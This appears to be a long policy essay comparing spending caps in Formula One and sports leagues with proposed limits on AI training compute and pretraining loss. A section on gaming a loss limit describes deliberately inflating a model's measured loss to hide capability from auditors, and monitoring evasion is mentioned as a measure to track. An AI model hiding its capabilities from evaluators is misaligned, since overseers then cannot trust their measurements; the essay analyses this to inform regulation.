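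Some exclusions, such as parental leave, remove a reason to treat employees badly. Others let rich teams keep outbidding poor ones for star drivers and brilliant technical directors, whose pay doesn't count toward the cap. A raise for an ordinary engineer does count, so it leaves less for car parts. RacingNews365 mentions the criticism that ordinary staff have lost out as a result. Lodi answers that the FIA does not restrict any particular type of cost, so each team chooses how much to spend on staff. That is true, but ordinary salaries remain under pressure because every team has to weigh them against spending on the car.

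A broad cap can save as much money as a narrow one while weakening competitors less. In the architects' contest with an elasticity of 2, the $5,000 cap on scale models left each firm spending $21,000 in total, with a strength of 9.7. A $21,000 cap on total spending would have saved each firm the same amount and left it with a strength of 10.5, because the firm could have split the money evenly between models and drawings.

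Firms also have less incentive to break the broad cap. The first dollar spent over it adds $1.19 to a firm's expected winnings, compared with $1.79 for the first dollar over the cap on models. The gain is smaller because the broad cap leaves a firm slightly short of everything, while the narrow cap leaves it short of models in particular. The higher strength also suits the FIA, which wants to make the engineering contest cheaper but otherwise preserve it.

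Formula One began capping spending on engines in 2023, two years after it did so for cars. New engine makers could spend an extra $25 million over the following three years to catch up. A spending cap can make an early mistake last longer, because a company with a bad engine cannot spend freely to fix it. The FIA therefore measures the engines during the season and gives relief to companies that have fallen behind. *FIA grants no new engine concessions after second review* (2026) describes the first results, in which Red Bull-Ford had the best combustion engine. Mercedes was 2 to 4% behind and received one additional upgrade in each of 2026 and 2027, while Audi, Ferrari and Honda were more than 4% behind and received two. The relief can also include more time on test benches and a higher spending limit.

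### What happens to teams that overspend

Red Bull broke the cap in 2021, the cap's first year. The FIA announced in October 2022 that the team had overspent by £1.86 million, or 1.6% of the cap, and had wrongly left several costs, including some of its catering, out of its reported spending. The FIA accepted that the excess would have been 0.4% if Red Bull had correctly claimed a tax credit. It fined the team $7 million and cut its wind-tunnel and CFD allowance by 10% for a year. Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen, who had won the 2021 championship in the last race of the season, kept his title.

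Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* reports that all ten teams complied in 2022 and 2023. The next overspend came in 2025. According to Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams' minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* (2026), Williams exceeded the cap by £627,000, or 0.48%, because it had not counted the administrative costs of changing its company structure. The FIA found no sign that Williams had sought an advantage. It fined the team and cut its wind-tunnel and CFD testing by 1.5% for a year.

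The cut in testing is the more important part of both penalties, because it makes the car slower however rich the team's owner is. Fines do not count towards the cap under the FIA's rules, so a team with a rich owner can pay one and still spend the full amount on its car.

The multiplicative formula gives a rough estimate of whether the cut in testing was large enough to deter overspending. If a team's strength rises in proportion to its total spending, Red Bull's 1.6% overspend would have raised its chance of beating an otherwise equal team from 50% to 50.4%. If testing has an exponent of one half, the 10% cut lowered that chance to 48.7% the next year, a change about three times as large. But an exponent of one half is probably too high, because testing is only one of many inputs. Red Bull's penalty outweighed its gain if the exponent was above 0.15. For Williams, the threshold is 0.32.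 Both thresholds assume that the FIA is certain to notice an offense, so a team that expected to get away with it half the time would need a penalty twice as large.

The penalties also arrive late. The FIA's review of the 2025 accounts took eight months and ended on November 25, 2026, almost a year after the last race of the 2025 season. A team can therefore overspend and win a championship before the penalty slows development of a later car. In 2023, when most of the testing cut applied, Red Bull won 21 of 22 races. It might have won by more without the penalty, but the cut clearly wasn't enough to bring it back to the other teams' level.

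### Did the racing get closer?

The evidence is mixed, partly because Formula One changed several rules at nearly the same time. Prince, in *The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance*, compared lap times in 2021 and 2022, allowing for differences between drivers, tracks and laps. The spread of lap times, measured by their standard deviation, fell by 8.8%. Prince attributes this to new car design rules introduced in 2022. But the cost cap also fell by $5 million that year and the sliding scale for testing became steeper, so comparing the two seasons cannot separate these effects.

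In *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, Foghsgaard and Nymand used data from every race from 1998 to 2023 to measure how close races were, how evenly teams shared success within a season, and how much the order changed from one season to the next. They found the effect of the financial rules ambiguous. Their data include only three seasons under the cap, and Red Bull dominated two of them.

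The list of champions is slightly more encouraging. Mercedes won eight team championships in a row up to 2021, and Red Bull and McLaren then won two each. The cap may have prevented one rich team from staying ahead indefinitely, but a new set of car rules that favoured different designers could also explain the change.

The FIA believes the cost cap may have helped bring the teams closer together, according to *F1's cost cap makes fightbacks more "painful", says FIA*. It also says that recovering from a slow start is now more painful, because a team that could once have bought a series of expensive upgrades has to find the money within its budget. So the cap could reduce the gap between rich and poor teams while making it harder for any team to catch up within a season.

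### When a league caps only players' pay

In most team sports, clubs spend the largest part of their budgets on players, so leagues usually start by capping players' pay. The Australian Football League (AFL) has done this since 1987 to stop rich clubs from buying all the best players. Clubs continued to compete by spending on the rest of their football departments. They hired more assistant coaches and sports scientists, and Collingwood, one of the biggest clubs, took its players to Arizona to train at altitude.

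In 2015 the league began to tax clubs that spent more than a set threshold on these departments, excluding players' pay. It lowered the threshold from A$9.7 million to A$6.2 million for 2021, after the pandemic had cut its income. It is hard to say how much of the earlier growth was leakage, because television income was rising and clubs would have spent some of it on coaches even without a limit on players' pay. But the league evidently thought that the player cap was no longer enough to keep the competition fair.

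American college sport went further. For decades, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) let universities give athletes scholarships and living costs but no salaries. Universities that wanted the best athletes spent money on other things that might attract them, such as the University of Oregon's locker room. They also competed for head coaches, a few of whom eventually earned more than $10 million a year. A famous coach improves the team and helps recruit players, so hiring one is a particularly good substitute for paying athletes.

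The NCAA tried to close part of this gap in the early 1990s by limiting the pay of one class of assistant coach to $16,000 a year. The coaches sued, and in 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that the limit broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors on prices and wages. Competitors may therefore know where spending is escaping their limits and still be unable to stop it lawfully. Professional leagues in the United States largely avoid this problem by negotiating their salary caps with a players' union.

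Another antitrust case, *House v. NCAA*, changed the limit on paying athletes. In June 2025 a judge approved a settlement that lets universities pay their athletes directly, up to about $20.5 million per university in the first year. The settlement does not cap what outside companies may pay athletes for endorsements, but athletes must report any deal worth $600 or more to a clearing house. If the deal is with one of the university's supporters or sponsors, the clearing house checks whether it has a genuine business purpose and a plausible price. Without this check, wealthy supporters could get around the cap by disguising salaries as endorsement fees.

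The settlement caps payments that are easy to count because they come from the university's own accounts. Whether the cap matters depends on the clearing house, which has the much harder job of judging what an athlete's endorsement is worth.

### The Clippers' sponsors

The National Basketball Association (NBA) caps what teams pay their players and forbids teams from arranging other income for them. A team may not even suggest one of its players to a sponsor. If the sponsor asks first, the team may only share the player's contact details.

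In September 2025 a podcast alleged that the Los Angeles Clippers had used a sponsor to pay their star, Kawhi Leonard, outside the salary cap. The league hired the law firm Wachtell Lipton to investigate. Its *Summary Report of Independent Investigators Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard* (2026) found that Leonard's uncle and business manager wanted the team to help him earn about $10 million a year off the court. According to the report, the team's president of business operations introduced him in June 2020 to three companies that hoped to do business with the Clippers. By the end of August all three had signed endorsement deals with Leonard. The deals paid him $18 million in total and required very little in return, and nobody announced them publicly.

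The scoreboard maker Daktronics told the investigators that while it was bidding to equip the Clippers' new arena, the team wanted it to "spend back" part of the money. According to Daktronics, the team suggested that it do so by paying Leonard $3 million a year for two years. When the Clippers later decided to spend more on the scoreboard, they asked Daktronics to pay Leonard more as well, and it added $2 million.

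The largest deal was with Aspiration, a company that sold environmental services and later went bankrupt. It agreed to pay Leonard $7 million in cash and $5 million in shares each year for four years, a total of $48 million. Aspiration's executives objected to the price. One of them then wrote that the deal should be fine if it was "cashflow neutral", because they had heard that the Clippers would send them matching business. The team's owner, Steve Ballmer, owned another arena, and an early draft of a contract for it included $7 million a year for Aspiration. The investigators concluded that this payment was linked to Leonard's.

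The companies promised Leonard $66 million in the four deals. How much of this was disguised salary depends on what his endorsement was worth to them. Experts told the investigators that the amount Aspiration promised was extraordinarily high for what he had to do.

On September 2, 2026, the NBA took five first-round draft picks from the Clippers, starting with the 2029 pick (Fortune, 2026). A first-round pick gives a team an early choice among the best young players entering the league. The NBA also fined the team $30 million and suspended its owner, Ballmer, for a year. NPR's *NBA suspends Clippers owner Ballmer, fines team $30M* adds that the league suspended two executives and penalized Leonard $700,000.

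The Clippers first called the investigation heavily biased and threatened legal action, but Ballmer accepted the penalties on September 13. By September 15, the team had paid the fine and Leonard had moved to Toronto (ESPN, *NBA weighed precedent before punishing Clippers in salary cap case*, 2026). The penalties are final because the players' union agreed to them, which ruled out arbitration, according to FanSided's *The Clippers may have surrendered to the NBA* (2026).

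### Why the cost cap has been easier to enforce

Formula One's rules guard against much of what the Clippers' investigators found. If a team buys something from a related company for less than fair value, it must count the fair value. Research costs count in the year the team does the research, so it cannot move them into a later season. A team that reuses equipment it wrote off before the 2026 rules began must add back some of the cost. Four senior executives and the team's ultimate owner must certify that the accounts are complete, and the team must keep its records, including emails, for five years.

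The FIA therefore has accounts it can check every year, whereas the NBA began its investigation after a podcast. The law firm spent a year on the case, conducted 73 interviews and reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents. It could require the Clippers and Leonard to cooperate, but not the sponsors. One company refused and another stopped cooperating, but Aspiration's records were available through its bankruptcy trustee. The case might never have come to light if Aspiration had stayed in business.

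The FIA would face the same difficulty if a team persuaded an unrelated sponsor to pay for secret research. In the years when it found every team compliant, some overspending may have gone undetected. Regulators of AI companies would have to consider similar evasion, since a developer could pay an outside firm for work that a cap forbids it to do itself.

The size and type of the penalty probably matter as much as the audit. In 2015 the NBA fined the Clippers $250,000 for trying to arrange an endorsement for another player. That was trivial for Ballmer, a former head of Microsoft, and five years later the team was doing much the same for Leonard. Losing five draft picks will make the team worse at basketball, and the salary cap makes it hard for the team to fix that by spending more.

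But such penalties are harder for a league to impose. The NBA's commissioner, Adam Silver, said that they also punish the team's fans. A league also has little interest in ruining one of its own teams. In 2000 the NBA took five first-round picks from the Minnesota Timberwolves for making secret contracts with a player, and later gave two of them back. FanSided suggests that the Clippers may have stopped fighting in the hope of similar treatment. If teams expect to recover part of what they lose, the penalty deters them less than it would if they expected it to stand.

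Formula One can also change its rules quickly. The 2026 financial regulations had reached their seventh issue by June 25, two days after the FIA's council approved the latest changes. By then the FIA had set rules for employees who split their time between racing and other work, and had exempted catering, one of the costs it had disputed with Red Bull. By contrast, the naval powers took eight years to extend their limits from battleships to cruisers. Formula One teams agree to the financial rules by taking part in the championship. A team that refuses has nowhere comparable to race, whereas a country that left the naval treaties could keep building ships.

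## Can algorithmic research make up for capped training compute?

Algorithmic research could probably make up for much of the lost compute if a cap applied only to the size of individual training runs. Researchers could still run experiments, and they keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A limit on a company's total research compute would be harder to offset, because experiments also need compute. How much harder depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, and published estimates disagree about whether the two are substitutes at all.

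### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants more research can rent more chips for experiments or hire more people. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, it should shift towards compute, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity σ:

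ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and employees was 2.58. At that value, researchers and compute would be good substitutes, and a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, rather than raw compute. They measure this by dividing research compute by training compute. In this version the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers contribute nothing without additional experiments.

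The results differ because the two inputs' prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute. When buyers spend a larger share of their money on an input as it becomes more expensive, they probably can't replace it easily.

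Both estimates rest on a weak measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu's only figure came from a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The estimate of 2.58 has a related problem. It largely reflects the growth of training runs, and companies may have trained larger models because those models were better, regardless of what researchers cost.

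The high estimate is also less stable than the low one. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and labour mild complements. The low estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

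The table shows how these differences affect the labour a company would need to keep its research going at the same pace if it lost part of its research compute while its largest runs stayed the same size. The weights are 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, as in the formula in Tadepalli's article on Anthropic's R&D compute.

| Elasticity | Labour needed after losing half | Labour needed after losing 90% |
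|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.50 times as much | 2.2 times as much |
| 1.49 | 1.60 times | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 1.76 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.89 | 1.85 times | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5 times | No amount is enough |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Whether the elasticity is 0.89 or 2.58 hardly matters for a moderate cut. After a 90% cut, however, a company would have to double its research staff if the elasticity is 2.58, or multiply it by twelve if it is 0.89.

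### A run ceiling makes experiments more plentiful

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, capping the size of training runs can let a company run more full-size experiments, meaning experiments as large as its main training run. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 75 for its main training run and 25 for research, the same ratio as in their data. Its research compute is enough for a third of a full-size experiment. If a regulator limits runs to 15 units and the company moves the other 60 into research, it has 85 units for experiments that need at most 15 each. That is enough for 5.7 full-size experiments, 17 times as many as before.

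So under the model in which compute looks like the tightest bottleneck, a cap on the size of training runs would loosen that bottleneck. The largest runs would stop growing, so every new chip would let the company run more full-size experiments, and researchers would become the scarce input. At an elasticity of zero, the additional experiments are useless unless the company also finds more people, or AI agents, to design and interpret them.

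The same model implies that a company that lost half its compute could halve the size of its runs and continue its research at the same pace. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that researchers can find improvements just as well with small models as with large ones.

### How quickly better methods replace compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as better algorithms or data reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of its speed vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year, including improvements made after pretraining. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objects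 that two or three models drive this result, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The commenter argues that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

If a ceiling cut a developer's training runs to a tenth of their size, software progress of 3 times a year would restore the developer's old capability in 25 months. At 16 times a year it would take 10 months, and at 60 times a year it would take 7. Most of that recovery is not leakage, because without the ceiling the developer would have used the same methods in larger runs.

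Leakage comes from the extra research that the ceiling causes. In the example above, the company's research compute rises from 25 to 85 units. With Tadepalli's weights and the same staff, research goes about 1.7 times as fast, so a threefold yearly gain from better methods becomes a gain of about 6.7 times. Whether this makes up for the ceiling depends on how quickly the company's training runs would otherwise have grown. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites growth of about five times a year between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, larger runs and better methods together would have improved the company's position 15-fold each year. On a logarithmic scale, the extra research recovers half of the growth that the ceiling takes away. If runs would only have doubled each year, the combined gain would have been sixfold, and the company would advance slightly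 faster under the ceiling than without it, though it would still have to recover from the initial cut.

### Improvements that only pay off in large runs

This calculation assumes that better methods help as much in small runs as in large ones, which is true of some methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

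The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, however, grew with compute in experiments described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. In runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer did as well as an LSTM with 6 times the compute. At 10¹⁷ FLOP the advantage was 28-fold, and the researchers extrapolated it to about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. At that rate of increase, a company that had to make its runs ten times smaller would lose a little over half of the transformer's advantage.

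The other large gain that depended on scale came in 2022, when researchers corrected the balance between model size and training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that they took years to notice the mistake partly because it mattered little until runs became very large. The remaining innovations in the experiments mostly gave the same gain at any scale, but less than tenfold in total. If this pattern continues, a low compute cap would make some improvements less valuable, and researchers might never find them or might reject them after testing them on models that were too small.

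Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect on the overall pace is small. He considers the case where training compute stays constant, as it would under a binding cap on the size of training runs. In his invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about threefold. If it had used the new methods in a run of the old size, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. The difference is small because run sizes grow only modestly between measurements.

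That is reassuring for a one-year forecast, but less so for a long-lasting cap. In Davidson's example, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold over three years, while a 2.5-fold gain compounds to 16-fold. Improvements that need large runs would also go unused until the cap ended. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data on how well their new methods perform at older run sizes, which would settle much of the question.

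### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the ability to do very large training runs already matters less than most people thought. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that it expected future models to be much bigger.

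In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. If so, a cap of 10²⁶ would have constrained Anthropic's best models but few others.

Several laws use similar numbers, but they impose safety duties on developers of larger models rather than forbidding large runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the European Union's threshold as 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering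 it to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes its training is unusually efficient.

Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the European threshold instead, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because training runs had been growing so quickly. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low as well as too high.

Kaplan goes further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it placed no limit on the pace of its internal research. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for that research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

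A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP on each training run would leave most of Anthropic's computing untouched. Assuming, roughly, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would have cost less than 2% of that, though much of the rest serves customers.

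### What chip export controls reveal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real experiment with scarce compute, though they limit a country's stock of chips rather than the size of a training run.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of how developers can respond. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Nvidia had made these chips for the Chinese market, with slower connections between them to comply with the first version of the rules, and DeepSeek wrote its training software to work around this limit. The model's size and the amount of training data imply that the run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That shows how efficient the final run was, but DeepSeek's figure leaves out the compute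 it used in earlier research and experiments to reach that efficiency.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best *open-weight* (publicly downloadable) model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The comparison covers only one skill and only released models. By September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its version of a broad capability index, while its best public model in early December scored 179.4. The lag behind American companies' internal models is therefore probably longer.

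Parrack estimated that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If the two labs had equally good methods, the Chinese lab would reach the US lab's current capability once those methods became 3.5 times as efficient. That would take about 14 months if efficiency triples each year, and about 5 months if it improves 16-fold. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a tenfold yearly improvement, the rate in rumours Davidson has heard about AI companies.

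If the rumours are right, ordinary software progress could explain the whole lag. If efficiency only triples each year, Chinese developers are about seven months closer to American developers than their own compute and equally good methods would allow. They might, for example, have learned from the outputs of American models, or used stockpiled chips or chips rented abroad that the estimates miss. Ansari notes that the export controls include no way to detect chips that reach China through other countries, or the use of foreign chips through cloud services. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown, so it is not yet possible to tell how much of the difference comes from good engineering and how much from gaps in the controls.

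Gundlach and colleagues offer another reason why a follower stays close. They use a standard formula for how a language model's loss falls with its training compute C, in FLOP:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Under this formula, a run of 10²³ FLOP outperforms one of 10²² by 0.125, but a run of 10²⁶ outperforms one of 10²⁵ by only 0.043. The advantage of a tenfold lead shrinks as everyone's compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best. They are less sure that this applies when models learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. Small differences in loss may also matter a lot. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.237, while the capability index rose from 169.9 to 179.4. Some of that gain may have come from reinforcement learning.

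The experiment also has a flaw that better data would not fix. Chinese developers could read American papers, use American models and see which approaches worked. If a cap applied to every developer in the world, none could learn from a rival with more chips. The export controls therefore show how quickly a follower can close a gap, but they are weak evidence of how fast the frontier would move if everyone had less compute.

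### When researchers run on chips

AI research agents make a ceiling on training-run compute easier to get around. The ceiling does not limit inference compute, which a company can use to run agents that do research. A company cannot hire thousands of good researchers in a month, but it can quickly switch chips from training a model to running copies of a research agent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how much this helps. AI agents can do some research tasks, and humans do the rest. The tasks are complements, so the ones that only humans can do limit total research output. Suppose agents can do half of the tasks and supply ten times as much labour as the human staff. With Tadepalli's elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the company does 4.3 times as much research as its staff could do alone. Doubling the chips that run the agents raises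 this multiple to only 4.8. If the agents could instead do three quarters of the tasks, the multiple would be 9.0.

A company under a ceiling on training-run compute can easily double its number of agents, but the ceiling may slow the arrival of models that can do more of the research tasks. The spare compute will be worth much more to companies whose agents can already do most research. Tadepalli also simulates AI progress with no additional chips or human researchers, and finds that it keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations. But his model leaves out limits on training compute and on experiments, which are the bottlenecks at issue here.

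Current agents seem to help noticeably but not overwhelmingly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast later in the year, but engineering is only part of research. In July, METR (2026) compared spending on agents with spending on human labour for research problems that people had already optimised heavily. For one of these problems, speeding up the training of a small language model, it preliminarily estimated that agents were competitive with human labour only up to somewhere between $0 and $3,000 of spending. Companies have released stronger models since then.

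People also disagree about whether agents caused the recent acceleration in AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's capability gains roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the reason, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The explanation may simply be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the acceleration is poor evidence that AI labour can replace other inputs.

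### Is compute still the bottleneck?

Most of the evidence that compute is not a bottleneck concerns the size of single runs. Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run ceiling frees compute for experiments. Total compute still appears to be a bottleneck, mostly because Kaplan considers it vital for research and Anthropic's spending on it has been growing about fourfold each year. This growth alone is weak evidence, since a company would also buy more compute if it were a cheap replacement for researchers. But together with the cost of testing new methods on large models, it suggests that a tight limit on total R&D compute would be much harder to offset than a run ceiling.

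Automation would widen this difference. Once agents do nearly all the research, a company can no longer make up for lost R&D compute by hiring. If a regulator halves the company's chips, the company can run only half as many agents and half as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's first model, its research effort then falls by half whether the elasticity is 2.58 or zero, because it has no other input to substitute.

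## Can data, reinforcement learning and inference make up for a smaller training run?

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about limiting pretraining. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed on November 22 that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Anthropic's Kaplan replied on December 4 that such a limit would be easy to game, miss progress from reinforcement learning, and push developers towards more of it.

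How well the limit would work depends on how much a developer can gain by other means once pretraining stops improving. Reinforcement learning can probably make up for a good deal. Inference scaling can do so for some tasks, but it requires extra compute with every use. Improving the quality of the training text also helps, but adding more of it makes little difference.

### The proposed limit on loss

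*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be or when it should start. But *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki names a level to worry about. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. Getting from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for the period since early 2026, but four and a half years at the earlier pace.

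Pachocki also listed four weaknesses of the idea, summarised in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Loss is hard to compare between companies. It does not correspond to any particular ability that evaluators could test. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

Kaplan's figures show how much leaving out later training matters. oaoage's Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

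| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The table also allows a rough comparison of the two routes. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10. From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed and the score rose by 22. If each 0.028 drop in loss adds 10 points, OpenAI would have had to lower its loss by about 0.06 to get those 22 points from pretraining, which was almost three years of progress at the time. One pair of models is weak evidence for that rate. o3 also uses more computing per answer than GPT-4o, so some of its gain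 comes from inference.

OpenAI's longer record is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If so, the flat stretch in its loss curve could be partly an artefact of the change. Kaplan's comparison starts with GPT-4o, so the change should not affect it.

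### How a developer could game the limit

If a model gives zero probability to even one token in the test text, its loss is infinite. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would therefore have infinite perplexity, even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could raise the loss more subtly by multiplying all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and giving the remaining 10% to gibberish. This would add 0.105 to the loss, so a model at 0.70 would measure just over 0.80. The company could then remove the gibberish before using the model.

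Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, it may be hard to tell gaming from research. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its next-token loss harder to interpret.

Comparing companies is an easier problem. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference. Defenders of the proposal replied that such adjustments were not hard. Companies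 also measure loss on their own private code, so, according to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could easily build a shared test set.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, conclude that the limit would be incomplete and open to gaming but still worth having. It would slow development somewhat, and companies could amend it as they learned how others got round it. Their main worry is a *software overhang*, meaning algorithmic progress that developers make but do not use while the limit holds. Someone could steal the unused advances, or a company could release them all at once if the limit ended. They would therefore prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well.

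They also note that Pachocki's proposal would create slightly less overhang than a cap on overall capability, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining. Leakage thus has one advantage, since developers cannot save for later the capability they have already gained through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would rather track several measures together, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

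### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of what V3 itself had taken. By December 2025 the company was spending more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on later training for V3.2. The American company xAI said in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

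Leading developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so the current share is uncertain. For most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, reinforcement learning probably cost less than $140 million, since a whole run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly that much.

The gains coincided with faster progress across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, and that the length of tasks models can complete has grown 40% faster since October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, but April is five months before OpenAI released o1, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the speedup.

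The index may also make the faster progress look broader than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because the developer can reward correct answers automatically. A developer under a pretraining limit might therefore keep improving its models at mathematics but make slower progress on work that is hard to grade.

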